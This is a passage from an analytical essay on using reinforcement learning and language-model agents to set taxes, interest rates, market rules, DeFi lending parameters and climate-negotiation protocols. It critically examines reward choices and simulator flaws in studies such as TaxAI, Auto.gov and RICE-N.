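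TaxAI also contains a value judgement outside the reward. The simulation ends early if inequality passes a threshold, if a household goes bankrupt, or if output can't cover consumption and government spending. Even a planner rewarded only for growth must therefore keep inequality below the designers' chosen limit to keep collecting rewards.

A year later, an overlapping team used TaxAI to test a new training method. *Learning Macroeconomic Policies based on Microfoundations* (Mi, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats taxation as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a rule and followers respond. To make the game manageable, it uses a *mean-field* approximation, in which each household responds to the overall distribution of households instead of to each one separately. In training, the households first learn to respond to a fixed government policy, then the government improves its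 taxes given those responses, and the two steps repeat.

The paper measures how far the result is from an equilibrium, which the AI Economist's experiments didn't do. The distance was 0.002 with 100 households and 0.023 with 1,000, compared with at least 0.65 when the researchers removed either part of the method.

With GDP as the goal and 1,000 households, the learned taxes produced about 17 times as much GDP per person as the Saez tax. But the same test casts doubt on the simulator. Under US federal taxes, the simulated economy lasted about 290 years with 100 households and only one year with 1,000. The real United States has many more households and has not collapsed, so beating its tax system in this simulator is weak evidence that the learned taxes would work better in practice.

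With 100 households, the income Gini was 0.21 under the Saez tax and 0.52 under the learned taxes. Mi and colleagues call the higher inequality "acceptable when optimizing GDP", since GDP per person was about four times as high under the learned taxes. That is true by definition, but a voter would still need a reason to make GDP the goal.

The researchers also tested what happens when some households imitate real people's decisions instead of using the learned behaviour. Those households ended up poorer, and GDP was higher when there were fewer of them. The paper concludes that "the government should encourage households to adopt" the learned behaviour. This would mean people changing how they work and save to match the model, although the project set out to fit taxes to people.

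### Language models as planners and citizens

RL planners need a huge amount of training. Gasztowtt and colleagues, whose experiments showed that the AI Economist's planner doesn't need to observe the economy, proposed using a large language model instead. In *Large Legislative Models*, the model is given a description of the problem and a list of the rules it has tried, with their scores, and proposes another rule. Simulated agents learn to respond to the new rule, and its score is added to the list, but the model itself doesn't change.

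The planner's score is usually the sum of the agents' rewards. The researchers tried GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same three simulated problems, including the apple harvest and the polluted river. Both models needed much less practice to find good rules than five other methods, including the AI Economist's, and ended with similar final scores.

This design has two attractions for a government. The language model produces a rule directly, so a legislature could read and debate it. The prompt can also include an expert report or, in principle, objections from people the rule affects. But the score still determines which rule is chosen, so an objection can influence which rules the model tries next but not how they are scored.

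Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, used a language model for the citizens too. Each of up to 100 workers has a skill level drawn from US census data and a short biography, such as that of a 32-year-old entrepreneur who resents high taxes. Workers choose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. At the start of each tax year, the planner can move the rate in each of the seven US tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points, and the simulator shares the revenue equally.

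The planner's reward is the sum of each worker's utility divided by that worker's pre-tax income. In one version, workers lose utility if the language model judges that someone with their biography would be dissatisfied with the taxes. This is the only reward in this group of projects that includes what citizens think of a rule, but it treats their opinion as a yes or no and turns it into a deduction from the total.

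In that version, the planner's schedule scored 93 per cent higher than the current US one. The schedule that the researchers treat as the Saez benchmark, which they found by searching around the planner's solution, scored 114 per cent higher than the US one. The Saez formula also outscored the planner in a simpler test with three brackets and no dissatisfaction. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which describes gains over Saez. Both Saez schedules were hard for the planner to beat because the researchers started from its solution to find them.

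Karten and colleagues also tried elections. At the end of each tax year, workers read each candidate's platform and voted to keep the current planner or replace it with a challenger. In a society of three workers, two repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25 per cent less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or drifted depending on who had won.

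Supporters of optimisation could fairly point out that, if language models imitate voters well enough, this suggests elections bring their own risks. The workers voted only on who would set the rates and had no say over the formula the researchers used to judge the results.

Work from 2026 concentrates on better simulators. The households in *Economic World Model* learn from survey data, and its forecasts for 2024 were within 0.8 per cent of actual US output, consumption and productive capital. It did less well on sudden turning points and on changes in individuals' working hours. A language model that tested tax policies in this simulator before choosing one achieved 8.9 per cent higher simulated GDP for 2025 than one that chose without testing, and 10.3 per cent higher in a simulated epidemic. The comparison measures the benefit of planning with a simulator, but doesn't show that either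 choice would beat a finance ministry's.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, surveyed the field and ranked simulators on six levels, from agents with fixed rules to models that researchers keep matching to a real economy. Most existing work is near the bottom. Simulators whose institutions change in response to events are still rare, so in most simulations the agents cannot reform the system they live under.

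### How a central bank's task becomes a reward

Central banks set a short-term interest rate to keep inflation under control and, in many countries, to support employment. The best-known formula for doing so is the *Taylor rule*, which the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993:

rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

Here r* is the interest rate, after inflation, at which the economy is in balance. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. If r* is 2, inflation is 4, the target is 2 and the output gap is 1, the rule gives a rate of 7.5 per cent (2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5). Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation.

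The Taylor rule says what to do, whereas a *loss function* measures how badly things have gone. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, use this one:

loss = (inflation − 2)² + 0.5 × (unemployment − 4.5)² + 0.1 × (change in the rate)²

With inflation at 4 per cent, unemployment at 5.5 per cent and a rate increase of half a point, the loss is 4 + 0.5 + 0.025 = 4.525. Squaring makes a two-point miss count four times as much as a one-point miss. The agent's reward is minus the loss.

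Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to keep inflation and the output gap close to their targets. They built a model from US data for 1987 to 2007 to predict the next quarter's economy, and trained the agent in it. According to Rawat, the best linear rule, a formula as simple as Taylor's, cut the loss by more than 35 per cent compared with common Taylor-style rules and with the interest rates the Federal Reserve actually set. More flexible rules cut it by over 43 per cent.

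The comparison with the Federal Reserve is less impressive than it sounds, because its officials were not trying to minimise this formula and had to act before anyone knew how the period would turn out. The data also stop just before the financial crisis.

In a more convincing test, Hinterlang and Tänzer tried their rules in eleven models that other economists had built. Rawat reports that inflation and output varied less under these rules than under the Taylor rules. Hinterlang and Tänzer's own model is open to the Lucas critique because it assumes that the economy's responses stay the same whatever the central bank does. Models like the other eleven generally include households and firms that look ahead and react to the rule, so success in them partly answers the critique. None of the tax planners has passed a similar test.

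Another approach is to have the public learn as well. In *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, a Bank of England working paper, Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) propose using RL to model people who are less than fully rational.

Wang and two colleagues at Stanford compared nine methods and baselines in a simple model based on US data from 1955 to 2025. Each quarter, the agent could raise or lower the interest rate by half a point or leave it unchanged. *Tabular Q-learning*, one of the oldest RL methods, performed best. It divides the possible states of the economy into 1,512 cells and keeps a running estimate of how well each action turns out in each cell.

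| Method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | −615 | 310 |
| Deep Q-network (a neural network) | −681 | 438 |
| Taylor rule | −683 | 502 |
| Never changing the rate | −715 | 409 |

The scores vary so much between simulations that the researchers call the difference between the top two methods negligible. Never changing the rate scored only about 5 per cent worse than the Taylor rule, so this test hardly distinguishes active policy from inaction. Wang and colleagues conclude that RL isn't ready to guide monetary policy directly but could support human decisions.

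### Why a central bank is the most favourable case

In monetary policy, an elected legislature or a treaty has usually set the goal already and given an independent body the job of pursuing it. A programmer would therefore not have to choose what society should want, which is much of the objection to a planner's reward. The usual reason for independence is that politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before elections and leave the inflation for later. An agent with a fixed reward would have no incentive to do this. The goal is also narrow, official statistics measure it, and the main policy tool is a single interest rate.

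Central banks already use optimisation. The Bundesbank (2023), Germany's central bank, describes "optimal policy projections", which calculate the path of interest rates and bond purchases that would best fulfil the mandate under a given forecast. *A primer on optimal policy projections* (Dengler, Gerke and colleagues, 2024) presents them as a way to derive recommendations for different scenarios. An RL agent that gave a central bank's policy committee another recommendation would be a modest change, and I see little in the argument about legitimacy that counts against it.

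Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions for this kind of delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). Two of them are that the legislature should set a clear goal that the public can monitor, and that unelected officials shouldn't make major choices about distribution or society's values. A reward function seems to meet the first condition fully. Whether it meets the second depends on how much the mandate leaves open, which in practice is a lot.

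US law requires the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. It sets no numerical targets for inflation or unemployment, and no weights for balancing the goals. The Federal Reserve itself chose the 2 per cent inflation target in 2012. Wang and colleagues had to supply all the other numbers in their formula, and they call their choice of weights "somewhat arbitrary".

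The weights can determine what the bank does. Suppose an oil shock has pushed up inflation, and the bank can respond strongly or gently. The strong response leads to 3 per cent inflation and 6.5 per cent unemployment, and the gentle one to 4 per cent and 5 per cent. Leaving aside the small penalty for changing the rate, Wang and colleagues' formula gives the strong response a loss of 3 and the gentle one 4.125, so the agent responds strongly. If unemployment has the same weight as inflation, which also fits the law, the losses are 5 and 4.25, and the agent responds gently. In the United States, the difference in unemployment would be about two and a half million people.

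The formula also squares the distance from 4.5 per cent, so it treats unemployment of 3.5 per cent as being as bad as 5.5 per cent. US unemployment was about 3.5 per cent at the end of 2019, with inflation close to 2 per cent, and few people thought unemployment was too low. In 2020 the Federal Reserve changed its published strategy to respond to "shortfalls" from maximum employment instead of "deviations" in either direction, and in 2025 it dropped the word "shortfalls" again. Each change would have required a different reward function, although Congress hadn't changed the mandate.

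A mandate also leaves open how quickly to bring inflation back to target, and what to do in a crisis, when a central bank may have to decide which markets to rescue. Committees make these judgements now. With an RL agent, whoever wrote the reward function would make them in advance.

The argument from delegation is therefore sound for a narrow task, but it doesn't extend easily to taxes. High interest rates hurt borrowers and help savers, and a central bank can largely ignore this because the legislature can still compensate the losers through taxes and benefits. A tax planner controls those taxes and benefits itself, so if its reward leaves something out, no other institution has the same tools to make up for it.

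### The rewards side by side

| System | What the planner sets | What the reward counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Economist | Income tax | Equality × total income, or utility weighted by inverse income |
| COVID-19 version | Federal payments | Deaths and output |
| TaxAI | Income tax, wealth tax, spending | GDP growth, inequality, total utility, or a mixture |
| Mean-field planner | The same as TaxAI | GDP |
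| *Large Legislative Models* | Taxes or incentives | Usually the sum of agents' rewards |
| LLM Economist | Income tax | Utility divided by income, in one version less a penalty for dissatisfaction |
| Hinterlang and Tänzer | Interest rate | Inflation and the output gap |
| Wang and colleagues | Interest rate | Inflation, unemployment and changes in the rate |

The last column consists almost entirely of measures that statistical agencies already publish or that economists routinely calculate from income, consumption and work. Some values that matter a great deal in politics appear in none of the rewards.

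The COVID-19 version leaves out freedom, since restrictions lower the reward only if they reduce output. A ban on visiting a dying parent doesn't lower the reward in itself, and the model has only a single scale of strictness, so it can't represent the difference between that ban and closing a bar. TaxAI leaves out the benefit of public services. Its government can spend part of national output, but the spending, even on a hospital, adds nothing to households' utility.

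None of the rewards takes into account whether people deserve what they have, or whether the losers keep coming from the same region or ethnic group. None of them protects an individual from a loss that benefits enough other people. Stability counts a little, through the limit on how often governors can change restrictions and the penalty for changing interest rates. That penalty made up about 0.1 per cent of the loss of Wang and colleagues' best agent.

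Designers could add some of these values to the reward or impose them as limits on the planner. Fair procedure is harder to add because it concerns how people choose the rule and the reward. The LLM Economist comes closest to including it by simulating elections, but an election improves the score only if the winner's taxes improve it.

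## Can a trained agent set market rules and protocol parameters?

RL is easier to try in private markets than in government. A company that runs an online marketplace sees every price and sale and can change its rules whenever it likes, whereas a finance ministry would need a legislature's consent before it let a planner set taxes. Researchers have trained agents to run auctions, to decide which sellers a shopper sees, and to set the terms of loans on a blockchain.

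### Auctions

Brero, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Sequential Price Mechanisms*, trained an agent to sell items by approaching buyers one at a time. It posts a price for each item still available, and the buyer buys what she wants, if anything. The agent then uses what has sold so far to choose whom to approach next and what to charge.

A buyer gets one offer, so she can't gain by bluffing and does best to accept if the item is worth more to her than the price. Simulated buyers can therefore follow this rule, which avoids the AI Economist's problem of training a planner on citizens who are still learning.

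The researchers used three rewards: welfare (the total value buyers place on what they get), revenue, and the value received by the worst-off buyer. In one example, there is a single item and two buyers, each equally likely to value it at 1 or 3. To maximise welfare, the agent can offer the item to the first buyer at a price of 2 and, if she refuses, give it to the second for free. Expected welfare is 2.5, the highest possible, and the seller collects 1 on average. An agent rewarded for revenue would ask each buyer for 3, or slightly less. The seller's average revenue rises to 2.25, but the buyers gain almost nothing, and a quarter of the time nobody gets the item.

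Brero and colleagues prove that no single price for both buyers achieves the best welfare in this example. So even an agent rewarded for welfare learns to charge one buyer 2 and give the other the same thing for free. The welfare formula ignores payments, so the difference in price doesn't affect the score. That may be fine for concert tickets, but people would object if a hospital allocated appointments this way.

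In larger tests with 20 buyers and five identical items, agents that adapted their prices did substantially better than the best fixed prices when buyers' values were related. The plots include only the best three of six training runs for every method, so readers can't tell from them how often training goes badly.

Buyers can bluff if they are able to send messages about their values before the offers begin. In *Stackelberg POMDP*, Brero and other colleagues trained an agent for this case with simulated buyers who learn what to report. In one small auction, the best rule without messages produced expected welfare of 0.38, while all 25 training runs with messages reached the maximum of 0.44.

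### Stopping pricing algorithms from colluding

Many online sellers let algorithms set their prices. In simulations, RL sellers can learn to keep prices high without agreement or communication, and antitrust law probably doesn't forbid this. Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, trained a platform's agent to prevent such pricing through the "buy box", the part of the page that promotes particular sellers. The agent sets a price threshold, and shoppers don't see sellers who charge more.

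In each round of training, two simulated sellers spend 50,000 steps learning which prices are most profitable under the platform's rule, and the platform receives no reward. The sellers then stop learning for 30 steps, during which the platform's reward is *consumer surplus*, the benefit shoppers get beyond what they pay. The agent therefore scores each rule by how sellers behave after adapting to it.

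Under the learned rules, both sellers ended up charging the lowest profitable price, and consumer surplus came close to its maximum. These rules beat two hand-designed ones, including a rule that shows only the cheaper seller. Agents that collected rewards while the sellers were still adapting did not beat the better hand-designed rule.

The reward counts only shoppers. Each item costs a seller 1, and the sellers choose from five prices. Putting two of these prices into the paper's formulas shows who gains and loses:

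| Price both sellers charge | Consumer surplus | Sellers' total profit | Total sales revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 1.21 |
| 1.81 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 1.47 |

Moving from the high price to the low one benefits shoppers and, on these figures, increases the combined gains of shoppers and sellers. But a platform that takes a percentage of sales would earn about a fifth less. The experiment shows that a platform could discourage collusion, but not why it would choose this reward over its own revenue. A competition authority could impose the reward, but it would then have to check what the platform had actually trained its agent to do.

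The simplest learned rule also failed badly when the sellers' costs rose. It used one fixed price threshold, so buyers were no longer shown sellers who couldn't afford to charge less than that, and consumer surplus fell to zero. A version whose threshold depended on current prices did much better after the researchers added random prices to its training. They tested only two sellers, at two higher costs, so it could still do badly in a real marketplace.

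### How a lending protocol works

A lending protocol is a set of programs on a blockchain that lets people lend and borrow without a bank. The largest is Aave.

Lenders deposit tokens into a shared pool and earn interest. The programs can't check a borrower's income or take her to court, so she must first deposit other tokens as collateral. The *collateral factor* is the share of the collateral's value that she may borrow. If it is 0.8, $100 of the cryptocurrency ether lets her borrow up to $80.

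If the collateral loses value and the loan exceeds a set limit, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral worth slightly more in return, at the borrower's expense. This is called *liquidation*. When prices fall too fast, the collateral can become worth less than the loan. The borrower then has no reason to repay and nobody has a reason to liquidate, so the protocol is left with *bad debt*.

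*Utilisation* is the share of deposits that borrowers have taken out. As it nears 100 per cent, lenders can't withdraw their money, so the protocol raises interest rates to encourage repayment and attract deposits. *Retro* (2026), by LlamaRisk, a risk-analysis group that Aave partly funds, gives the settings for wrapped ether (a form of ether that such programs can handle). Under the settings in early February 2026, the borrowing rate rose from 0 per cent at zero utilisation to 2.35 per cent at 92 per cent utilisation, then by another 8 percentage points between 92 and 100 per cent. At 96 per cent utilisation, halfway along the steep part, borrowers therefore paid 2.35 + 4 = 6.35 per cent.

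The rate moves automatically, but somebody has to choose the shape of this curve and the collateral factor. On Aave, holders of the AAVE token set these protocol parameters by discussing proposals on a forum and voting in proportion to their holdings. An investor with no loans or deposits in the protocol can therefore have thousands of votes, even though someone who keeps her life savings there may have none.

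### Auto.gov and one change in a parameter

In *Auto.gov*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing much of this process with a trained agent. Their simulator has three pools, one each for wrapped ether, a token pegged to the dollar, and an invented token with an unstable price. One scripted user represents the whole market. The agent observes features of each pool, such as prices, deposits, loans and utilisation, and raises, lowers or keeps that pool's collateral factor.

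The reward is the change in the protocol's net position:

net position = available funds + loans owed to the protocol − deposits owed to lenders − bad debt

Suppose lenders have deposited $1 million, and borrowers have posted another $1 million of ether as collateral and always borrow the maximum. The agent raises the collateral factor from 0.5 to 0.6. Auto.gov's borrowing rate is 1 ÷ (b × (1 − utilisation)), where b is a constant that I set to 50. I also assume the protocol keeps a tenth of the interest.

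| | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total loans | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Utilisation | 50% | 60% |
| Borrowers' rate | 4% | 5% |
| Lenders' rate | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Protocol's yearly income | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Fall in ether's price that causes bad debt | more than 50% | more than 40% |

Lending the extra $100,000 earns no reward by itself, because available funds fall by as much as loans rise. The reward comes from interest. On the first day, borrowers owe another $82.19, of which the protocol owes lenders $73.97, and the remaining $8.22 is the reward. Under the old factor, the reward would have been $5.48.

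Suppose ether loses 45 per cent of its value before anyone can liquidate. The collateral is then worth $550,000, which would have covered the old loans but leaves $50,000 of bad debt under the new factor, equal to 50 years of the extra income. If this were the only kind of crash, an agent maximising the reward should choose the higher factor when it expects such a crash less than once every 50 years.

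Borrowers may see the matter differently, especially if the agent later cuts the collateral factor back to 0.5. Auto.gov also uses that factor as the liquidation limit, so the cut would put these borrowers over the limit overnight, although they had followed the rules and ether's price hadn't moved. With a liquidation bonus of 5 per cent, getting back under the limit would cost them about $10,500. Xu and colleagues leave the bonus out of their model because the liquidator gains what the borrower loses, so the protocol's net position doesn't change.

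In practice, changes to these parameters can leave borrowers with little protection against a fall in price. *Narrowing price cushions leave Bitcoin loans vulnerable to 4.7% price dips* (Wright, 2026) describes an Aave proposal from September 2026 to let people borrow up to 81 per cent of the value of two bitcoin-backed tokens. Someone who borrowed the maximum would face liquidation after a price fall of 4.7 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent under the previous limit.

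### What Auto.gov's agent learned

Training took about 21 minutes on a laptop. In some simulations the user also attacked the protocol by inflating the invented token's price 200-fold, borrowing against it and never repaying. The trained agent chose lower collateral factors when attacks were possible, and usually ended up giving the unstable token the lowest factor. It also learned to change the factors less often, because the designers had scripted the user to become more cautious after each change.

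Xu and colleagues compared the agent with a protocol that kept all three factors at 0.8. The agent ended with a higher net position in the trained simulations they plotted, but they chose those simulations from among its better-scoring ones. The fixed protocol also accepted the easily manipulated token on the same terms as the dollar token, whereas in the paper's own data Aave tends to give volatile tokens lower factors. The comparison therefore does little to test the agent against Aave's voters.

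The agent also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, so a loss 90 steps ahead counts for about 1 per cent of the same loss today. If each step is a day, a decision that slowly drives lenders away over a year barely lowers the discounted reward the agent is trained to maximise.

### Learning interest rates from Aave's records

Qu, Gogol and colleagues (2025), in *From Rules to Rewards*, did without a simulator. They used *offline RL*, which learns from a fixed set of records, and trained on daily data from Aave's wrapped bitcoin and wrapped ether pools between March 2021 and February 2025. The agent observes deposits, debts, interest rates and measures of volatility, and changes the rates that lenders receive and borrowers pay. Its reward is

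reward = −α(U − U*)² − βB + βλS − γ((change in B)² + (change in S)²)

U is utilisation and U* its target, B is the borrowing rate and S is the rate lenders receive. The last term penalises sudden changes in either rate. The Greek letters are weights, and λ (lambda) sets how much lenders' returns count relative to borrowers' costs. If λ is 1.5, one more percentage point for lenders offsets 1.5 more points charged to borrowers. A legislature would treat that trade-off as the main question, but here the researchers adjusted λ during training, and the paper doesn't give its value. The formula doesn't include bad debt.

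Qu and colleagues compared three methods. *Behaviour cloning* copies the rate changes in the records. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) estimates the long-run reward of each action but lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the records, because there is little evidence about them. *TD3-BC* favours actions with higher estimated rewards but penalises departures from the recorded ones. The researchers preferred TD3-BC, mainly because CQL's training was unstable and behaviour cloning can't improve on past decisions.

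They report that TD3-BC's rates varied 0.45 to 1.57 per cent more than Aave's over the whole period, and up to 84 per cent more in periods they call stressed. They read this as responsiveness, though the reward explicitly penalises rate changes. The 84 per cent increase is also tiny in absolute terms, from about 0.005 to 0.01 percentage points.

According to the abstract, the method adapts to the market crash of May 2021 and to March 2023, when the dollar-pegged token USDC lost its peg. The paper reports no result for May 2021. For March 2023, it reports that Aave's rates barely moved while the agent briefly raised the lenders' rate, but it doesn't give the size of the increase. The agent had trained only on the bitcoin and ether pools. No period in the paper's table of stressed volatility includes either event.

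The training data also included March 2023 and the two other crises the paper discusses, so "preemptive" overstates the agent's response. The records show only how people borrowed and repaid at Aave's rates, so the Lucas critique applies here too. A higher rate might have calmed borrowers or driven them to a rival. The study shows that an agent can produce plausible-looking rates from past data, but it gives no evidence that those rates would have prevented any bad debt.

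### What runs on live protocols

Automated systems have changed parameters on real protocols, but the published rules behind them are fixed formulas, with no sign of RL. Unchained's *Aave is using new oracles by Chaos Labs to automate its risk* reports that in November 2024 Aave's token holders approved automatic changes to the interest-rate settings for wrapped ether in one of its markets. The system used oracles from Chaos Labs, the company that managed Aave's risks. It changed parameters in less than a minute, compared with an average of 96 hours before.

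Aave then automated its limits on total deposits and loans for many tokens. A proposal on Goverland, a site for protocol votes, let the system change each limit by up to 30 per cent, no more than once every three days, for 15 named tokens on one network. Chaos Labs' *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025) reports 140 such updates on three networks by May 2025. The company also named the trading protocol GMX as a user of its automated system.

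Bounds on each step can still allow a large total change. Ten increases of 30 per cent, which would take about a month, multiply a limit by almost 14.

A later system controlled the steep part of the interest-rate curve, the 8 extra points in the wrapped ether example. Its formula is simple enough to check by hand. While utilisation is above the threshold, the system multiplies the steepness by

exp(k × overshoot × time)

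where k is a constant and the overshoot runs from 0 at the threshold to 1 at full utilisation. When utilisation drops back, the steepness decays towards a floor. Chaos Labs' *Introducing the Aave Slope2 Risk Oracle* says the system acts within preset limits and needs no new vote for each change. For wrapped ether, the floor was 8 points and the most it could move was 4 points every eight hours.

The system failed its first real test in February 2026. Utilisation rose above the threshold on 6 February, and according to LlamaRisk the system first responded six hours later, by cutting the steepness to 6.5 points when it should have raised it. That was also below the system's own floor. On 14 February someone withdrew about $139 million, and utilisation soon reached 99.85 per cent. The system didn't react for 43 hours. The borrowing rate peaked at about 9 per cent, whereas the setting that the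 system had replaced would have allowed more than 22 per cent.

LlamaRisk suspects that the limit on each change slowed the system down, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the limit would have let the steepness climb from 8 to 20 points within a day. Nobody outside Chaos Labs could settle the question, because the token holders had approved a published formula but couldn't see the values in use. LlamaRisk was Aave's other risk adviser and soon took over Chaos Labs' work, so it had something to gain from the criticism, but anyone can check the rate changes on the blockchain.

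This episode shows how useful a readable rule is, though it isn't evidence against RL, which played no part in it. LlamaRisk could tell that something had gone wrong because the formula requires the steepness to rise when utilisation is too high. If a neural network had made the same cut, its defenders could have said that the cut reflected something people had missed.

Chaos Labs left Aave in April 2026, citing losses on the contract and disagreement about how to manage risk. Its transition plan switched off the automated systems that set deposit limits, loan limits and interest rates, and one that priced certain tokens. People went back to changing the parameters by hand. LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* (2026) says each change needs signatures from both LlamaRisk and Aave Labs, the protocol's main developer.

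LlamaRisk has since proposed a new automated system, beginning with tokens that pay out a fixed amount on a set date. Under *Upgrade PT Risk Oracle to Protocol-Owned Infrastructure on CRE*, token holders own every contract, the risk manager can only propose changes, and the blockchain records the settings. The formula limits how far each update can lower a token's official price but not how far it can raise it, because a lower price pushes borrowers towards liquidation. This choice favours borrowers, and the proposal gives the reason for it, so anyone who disagrees can dispute that reason.

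### Do large token holders lose their influence?

Xu and colleagues say a trained agent "eliminates" the influence of a few large token holders. The claim has some merit. A person with a big loan against an obscure token can vote to raise that token's collateral factor. An agent that responds only to market data would at least stop them from setting it themselves.

But the paper also describes its agent as making semi-automated proposals. If token holders vote on those proposals, the large holders can still reject any they dislike. If the agent's choices take effect directly, somebody has to choose the reward, build the simulator and decide when to retrain, and on Aave the token holders would make or approve those choices. Large holders would lose many small decisions but keep control over how the agent makes them. They would probably be happy with Auto.gov's reward, since it counts the protocol's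 profit and a profitable protocol tends to have a more valuable token.

Token voting is a poor form of democracy, but token holders do reject some proposals. Xu and colleagues mention a January 2021 proposal to raise the AAVE token's liquidation limit so that people could borrow against the token more safely. The community rejected it after three weeks of discussion. Token holders can also reverse a decision that turns out badly, without having to express their complaint as a formula.

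In November 2026 LlamaRisk proposed freezing three tokens in Aave's main market. EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026) reports that the founder of StakeWise, which issues one of the tokens, asked in a signed forum post for a separate vote on it. Rocket Pool, which is behind another of the tokens, asked for a separate review. Both could appeal to fairness or to their token's history and hope to persuade enough voters. If an agent trained on Auto.gov's reward made the decision, only an argument that the freeze was bad for the protocol's profits could change it.

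## What happens when the simulator or the reward is wrong?

Aave's users could tell that its interest-rate system had failed because the published formula shows which way the rate should move. A mistake inside a simulator is harder to notice because an agent is scored on how well it does in the economy as programmed, and it can score just as high when the program contains an error. In one of the clearest examples, a simulator's tariffs had no effect on the countries they targeted.

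### Negotiating over the climate in RICE-N

In 2022 a team that included Stephan Zheng, the AI Economist's lead researcher, released RICE-N, a simulator of the world's economy and climate. It adds negotiation to RICE, a model that the economists William Nordhaus and Zili Yang published in 1996.

An RL agent runs each of 27 regions. Every five simulated years, it chooses how much of the region's output to save, how far to cut emissions, how much to import, how much to let other regions buy from it, and what tariffs to charge. Its reward rises with the region's consumption. A region pays for its own emission cuts while all 27 share the benefit, so each does best if the others do the cutting.

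Before making these choices, the regions negotiate under a set of rules called a protocol. In one protocol, Bilateral Negotiation, each region tells every other region how much it will cut and how much it wants that region to cut in return. A region must then cut by at least the highest amount it has accepted. RICE-N has no world planner, so the public rule it tests is the protocol. The organisers ran a competition for teams to design better protocols.

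Tariffs matter here because nobody can order a country to cut its emissions; other countries can only make refusing expensive. Nordhaus proposed a *climate club*, whose members agree on a level of emission cuts and charge a uniform tariff on all goods from countries that do less.

### How a tariff missed its target

Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023) entered the competition and also audited the simulator. In *AI4GCC*, they report picking a region at random and making all the others charge it a fixed tariff. They ran this test 1,000 times at each of three tariff levels. The targeted region's reward didn't differ significantly from its reward with no tariffs, or with the tariffs that trained agents chose.

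They then fixed trade at a high level, where tariffs should do the most damage. Raising tariffs from zero to the maximum left the targeted region's reward unchanged and lowered the reward of the region imposing them by 0.02 to 6.5 per cent.

The cause was a mistake in the accounts. Suppose region B ships 10 units of goods to region A, and A imposes a tariff of 50 per cent:

| | No tariff | 50% tariff |
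|---|---|---|
| Goods subtracted from B's own consumption | 10 | 10 |
| Goods added to A's consumption | 10 | 5 |
| Tariff revenue counted in A's reward | 0 | 0 |

The tariff reduces what A consumes, but the simulator still subtracts the full 10 units from what B has left. B is no worse off than before, and five units disappear from the simulation. The simulator also calculates A's tariff revenue but never uses it, so A gets nothing for the goods it has lost.

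Ossa and Redding (2026) explain in *The Economics of Tariffs* that an economy large enough to influence world prices can shift part of a tariff's burden onto foreign exporters. If country A is a big customer of country B, B's exporters have to accept a lower price or sell elsewhere, and A's government keeps the tariff revenue. In RICE-N, neither the lower price nor the revenue affected any agent's reward.

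Even more strangely, not trading at all raised every region's reward by 1 to 2,322 per cent compared with trading as much as possible. The largest increases probably come from regions whose rewards were close to zero. Exports reduced what a region had left to consume, and its imports didn't make up for the loss. An embargo would therefore raise its target's reward, and the audit concludes that states "have no leverage with which to negotiate".

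The regions could still appear to negotiate well. Renting and colleagues found that Bilateral Negotiation performed better after one episode of training than after extensive training. After one episode, agents still choose more or less at random, and the protocol turns random choices into ambitious promises. The auditors counted 54 proposals that affect each region. If regions accept half of them at random, and the proposals cover ten levels of emission cuts equally often, the chance that at least one accepted proposal requires the highest level is 94 per cent. The simulator then blocks any smaller cut. Agents with more practice presumably learn to avoid such promises, which raises their own rewards but lowers the climate score.

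The auditors also tried all 100,000 combinations of the five kinds of choice, with every region making the same choices. These produced only 100 different results on the competition's climate and economic scores, one for each pairing of savings level and emission cuts, so trade and tariffs made practically no difference.

For the part of the competition that ranked entries only by score, the team submitted three protocols that had trained for a single episode. They admitted that this was not in the spirit of the competition.

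### Climate clubs after the audit

The same team also wrote a policy brief recommending a climate club. Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, designed a protocol called Basic Club, in which the tariff on a country depends on how little it cuts. For example, a club at level 9 must charge a country at level 7 a tariff of at least 3 on a ten-level scale. They compared the warming over a century under three arrangements:

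| Arrangement | Warming |
|---|---|
| No negotiation | 4.43°C |
| Basic Club, with members free to break their promises | 3.20°C |
| Basic Club | 2.09°C |

In the simulator, the version with breakable promises best balanced climate and output. The team still recommended the stricter version because they thought the simulator understated the harm from an extra degree of warming. They had good reason to think so, since simulated climate damage reduced output by only about 8.5 per cent even with no emission cuts.

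The lower warming can't have come from tariffs hurting outsiders, because in this simulator they didn't. It more likely came from the rule that members must keep their promises, which the simulator enforced by removing their other options. When members could break promises, the reduction in warming shrank by almost half. Since nobody can remove a real government's options, a real club would have to rely on the tariff, and this experiment gives no evidence that the tariff would be enough. Wozny and colleagues acknowledge that the tariff mechanism needs correcting before anyone can properly test how robust clubs are.

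Two of the auditors, Phillip Wozny and Erman Acar, later joined the RICE-N team. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) report in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* that Basic Club and Bilateral Negotiation both significantly reduce warming with a minor drop in production, and distribute costs more fairly than when there is no negotiation. According to Rawat, clubs that enforced their rules with border tariffs were self-sustaining in the configurations tested.

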